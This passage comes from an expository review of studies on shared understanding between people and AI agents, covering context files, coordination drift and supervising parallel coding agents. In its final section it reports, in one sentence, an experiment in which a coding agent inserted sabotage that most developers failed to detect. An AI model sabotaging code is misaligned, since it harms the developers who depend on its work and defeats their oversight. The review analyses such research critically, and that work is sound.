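The last column shows roughly how often a program would be right if it always gave the most common answer. The models beat this rate for Followers but mostly not for Guides, although the comparison is rough because Guides may have given more varied answers. The test covered only six sessions, but it is one of the few direct tests of whether an AI system can model a person. On this evidence, models are better at inferring what partners have in common than private reasons.

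In about half the sessions, the Guide could watch the Follower draw. These pairs reported more agreement, but their routes were no more accurate (65 percent, against 67 percent for pairs without the view). They also sent fewer messages, about 65 a session compared with about 83. The theory of common ground predicts a difference in this direction, but with only 25 sessions the difference could be due to chance, and the puzzle pairs with GPT-4.1 did not show it.

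The "alignment factor" of Lu and colleagues is different in kind. Each simulated agent starts a software task with a factor of .30, and a language model raises or lowers it according to how helpful the messages the agent receives are. The simulation then calculates

effective progress = hours worked × alignment factor.

An agent that works for ten hours at a factor of .30 makes three hours' progress. If it spends half an hour of that time in a meeting that raises the factor by .27, the remaining 9.5 hours give 9.5 × .57 = 5.4 hours' progress. The benefit of alignment is therefore an assumption of the simulation, not a finding. The factor also doesn't compare one agent's knowledge with another's, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a high value doesn't guarantee working code.

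The simulation can still show the consequences of assuming that understanding helps and talking takes time. In the most complex task, agents that communicated freely reached a higher factor than agents that weighed whether each message was worth sending (.65 against .55), but took longer to finish (28 hours against 25). Lu and colleagues say that weighing messages this way improved efficiency by over 40 percent, but their main results show a gain of 9 to 13 percent over free communication.

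### Files that outlast their meaning

Agents that work for long periods often rely on shared files instead of conversation. A team may keep its goals, plans and meeting notes in a repository, a store of files that both people and agents can read. These files can go out of date without anyone noticing, like the old leg of the route in the Birmingham aircraft's flight computer.

Lindley and colleagues argue that shared information is not enough, because a goal or plan saved in a file can stay the same while its significance for the work changes. They use the term "coordination continuity" for how well a team maintains a workable basis for acting together as this happens. In their account, people build this basis and act on it, their interpretations drift apart, and they have to rebuild it. They don't have to agree on everything, but they should check whether a file is still current before taking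 an action that would be hard to undo.

Their evidence comes from three cases in 2026. The first followed four members of a small scientific team. The team kept notes and specifications in a common store, and had an agent ask questions one at a time until the plan was clear. Three members gave three different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement nobody had noticed. But much of the discussion never reached the files. When one specialist handed work to another, the files often showed what an agent had done but not why.

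In the second case, seven members of a machine learning team took part. Team members sometimes believed they were pursuing the same objective when their priorities differed slightly, and did not find out until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more than any one person could follow.

The third case was the researchers' own repository, which held 186 meeting transcripts. Their agents consulted the written goals first, but the team often did not update those goals when its thinking changed in meetings.

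These cases make the problem believable but do not show how common it is or how much harm it does. Two are small interview studies and the third comes from the researchers' own workplace, and the researchers used AI to help analyse the material. Lindley and colleagues say that they have not yet tested the framework and that their interviews do not directly measure anyone's mental model. The framework also needs a way to tell harmful drift from harmless drift before something goes wrong, or it will be open to the same criticism as lost awareness, that it is circular.

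Many software projects include a shared context file that tells coding agents how the project is organised and how to work on it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 300 established programming tasks and 138 new ones. Files that the agents generated slightly lowered the success rate, and files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 percent on average, but neither change was significant. The agent-generated files also raised costs by 20 to 23 percent.

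The agents did follow the instructions in the files, and tested and explored more as a result. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents. Khatri argues that the agents failed because they lacked programming skill, not knowledge of the project, so a file could not have helped.

Lindley and colleagues cite Gloaguen's result as a sign that recorded context is necessary but not sufficient. The result supports only the claim that it is not sufficient, because the agents did about as well without a file. It is also a poor test of shared understanding, because each agent worked alone and the researchers had rewritten the new tasks to be precise and complete, which removed much of the ambiguity a shared file might resolve. Tests of the finished code also do not measure whether an agent followed a team's conventions.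 When Huang and colleagues removed information the agents needed, success rates fell sharply. A shared file is therefore most likely to help when it contains something the agent needs and cannot find elsewhere, and Gloaguen and colleagues likewise advise developers to include only such instructions.

### Keeping track of several agents

Programmers now often run several coding agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who do this, most of whom typically ran two to four sessions. Some had not noticed that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, or had lost track of which session was doing what.

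Part of the problem is that agents write faster than people can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. If three agents wrote continuously, a person reading without a break could read only 4 or 5 percent of their output. Supervisors therefore have to choose what to read, and a good mental model of the agents should help them choose well.

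This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem, but the study did not measure lost awareness. In an experiment, 16 developers worked on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes each, once with ordinary tools and once with a planning aid, a log and a display showing which agents needed attention. With the aids, they completed an average of 5.7 of six tasks, compared with 4.2 without them, and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. They also rated their awareness higher, but such ratings have the same weakness as SART. A SAGAT-style test could measure whether developers knew which agents were waiting and which were editing the same file.

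The developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They also did not have to review the code, so finishing more tasks does not show that they understood what the agents had written. Long and colleagues cite another experiment in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. That figure does not measure what the developers knew about the code.

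Field experiments with AI teammates do not yet fill this gap. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports field experiments on teamwork, productivity and performance, but none of these outcomes measures shared mental models or situation awareness. Lindley and colleagues (2026) describe cases from real work, but these were not experiments and measured neither. A field experiment could add a simple measure by occasionally asking workers what their agent is doing and will do next, then comparing their answers with the agent's log.
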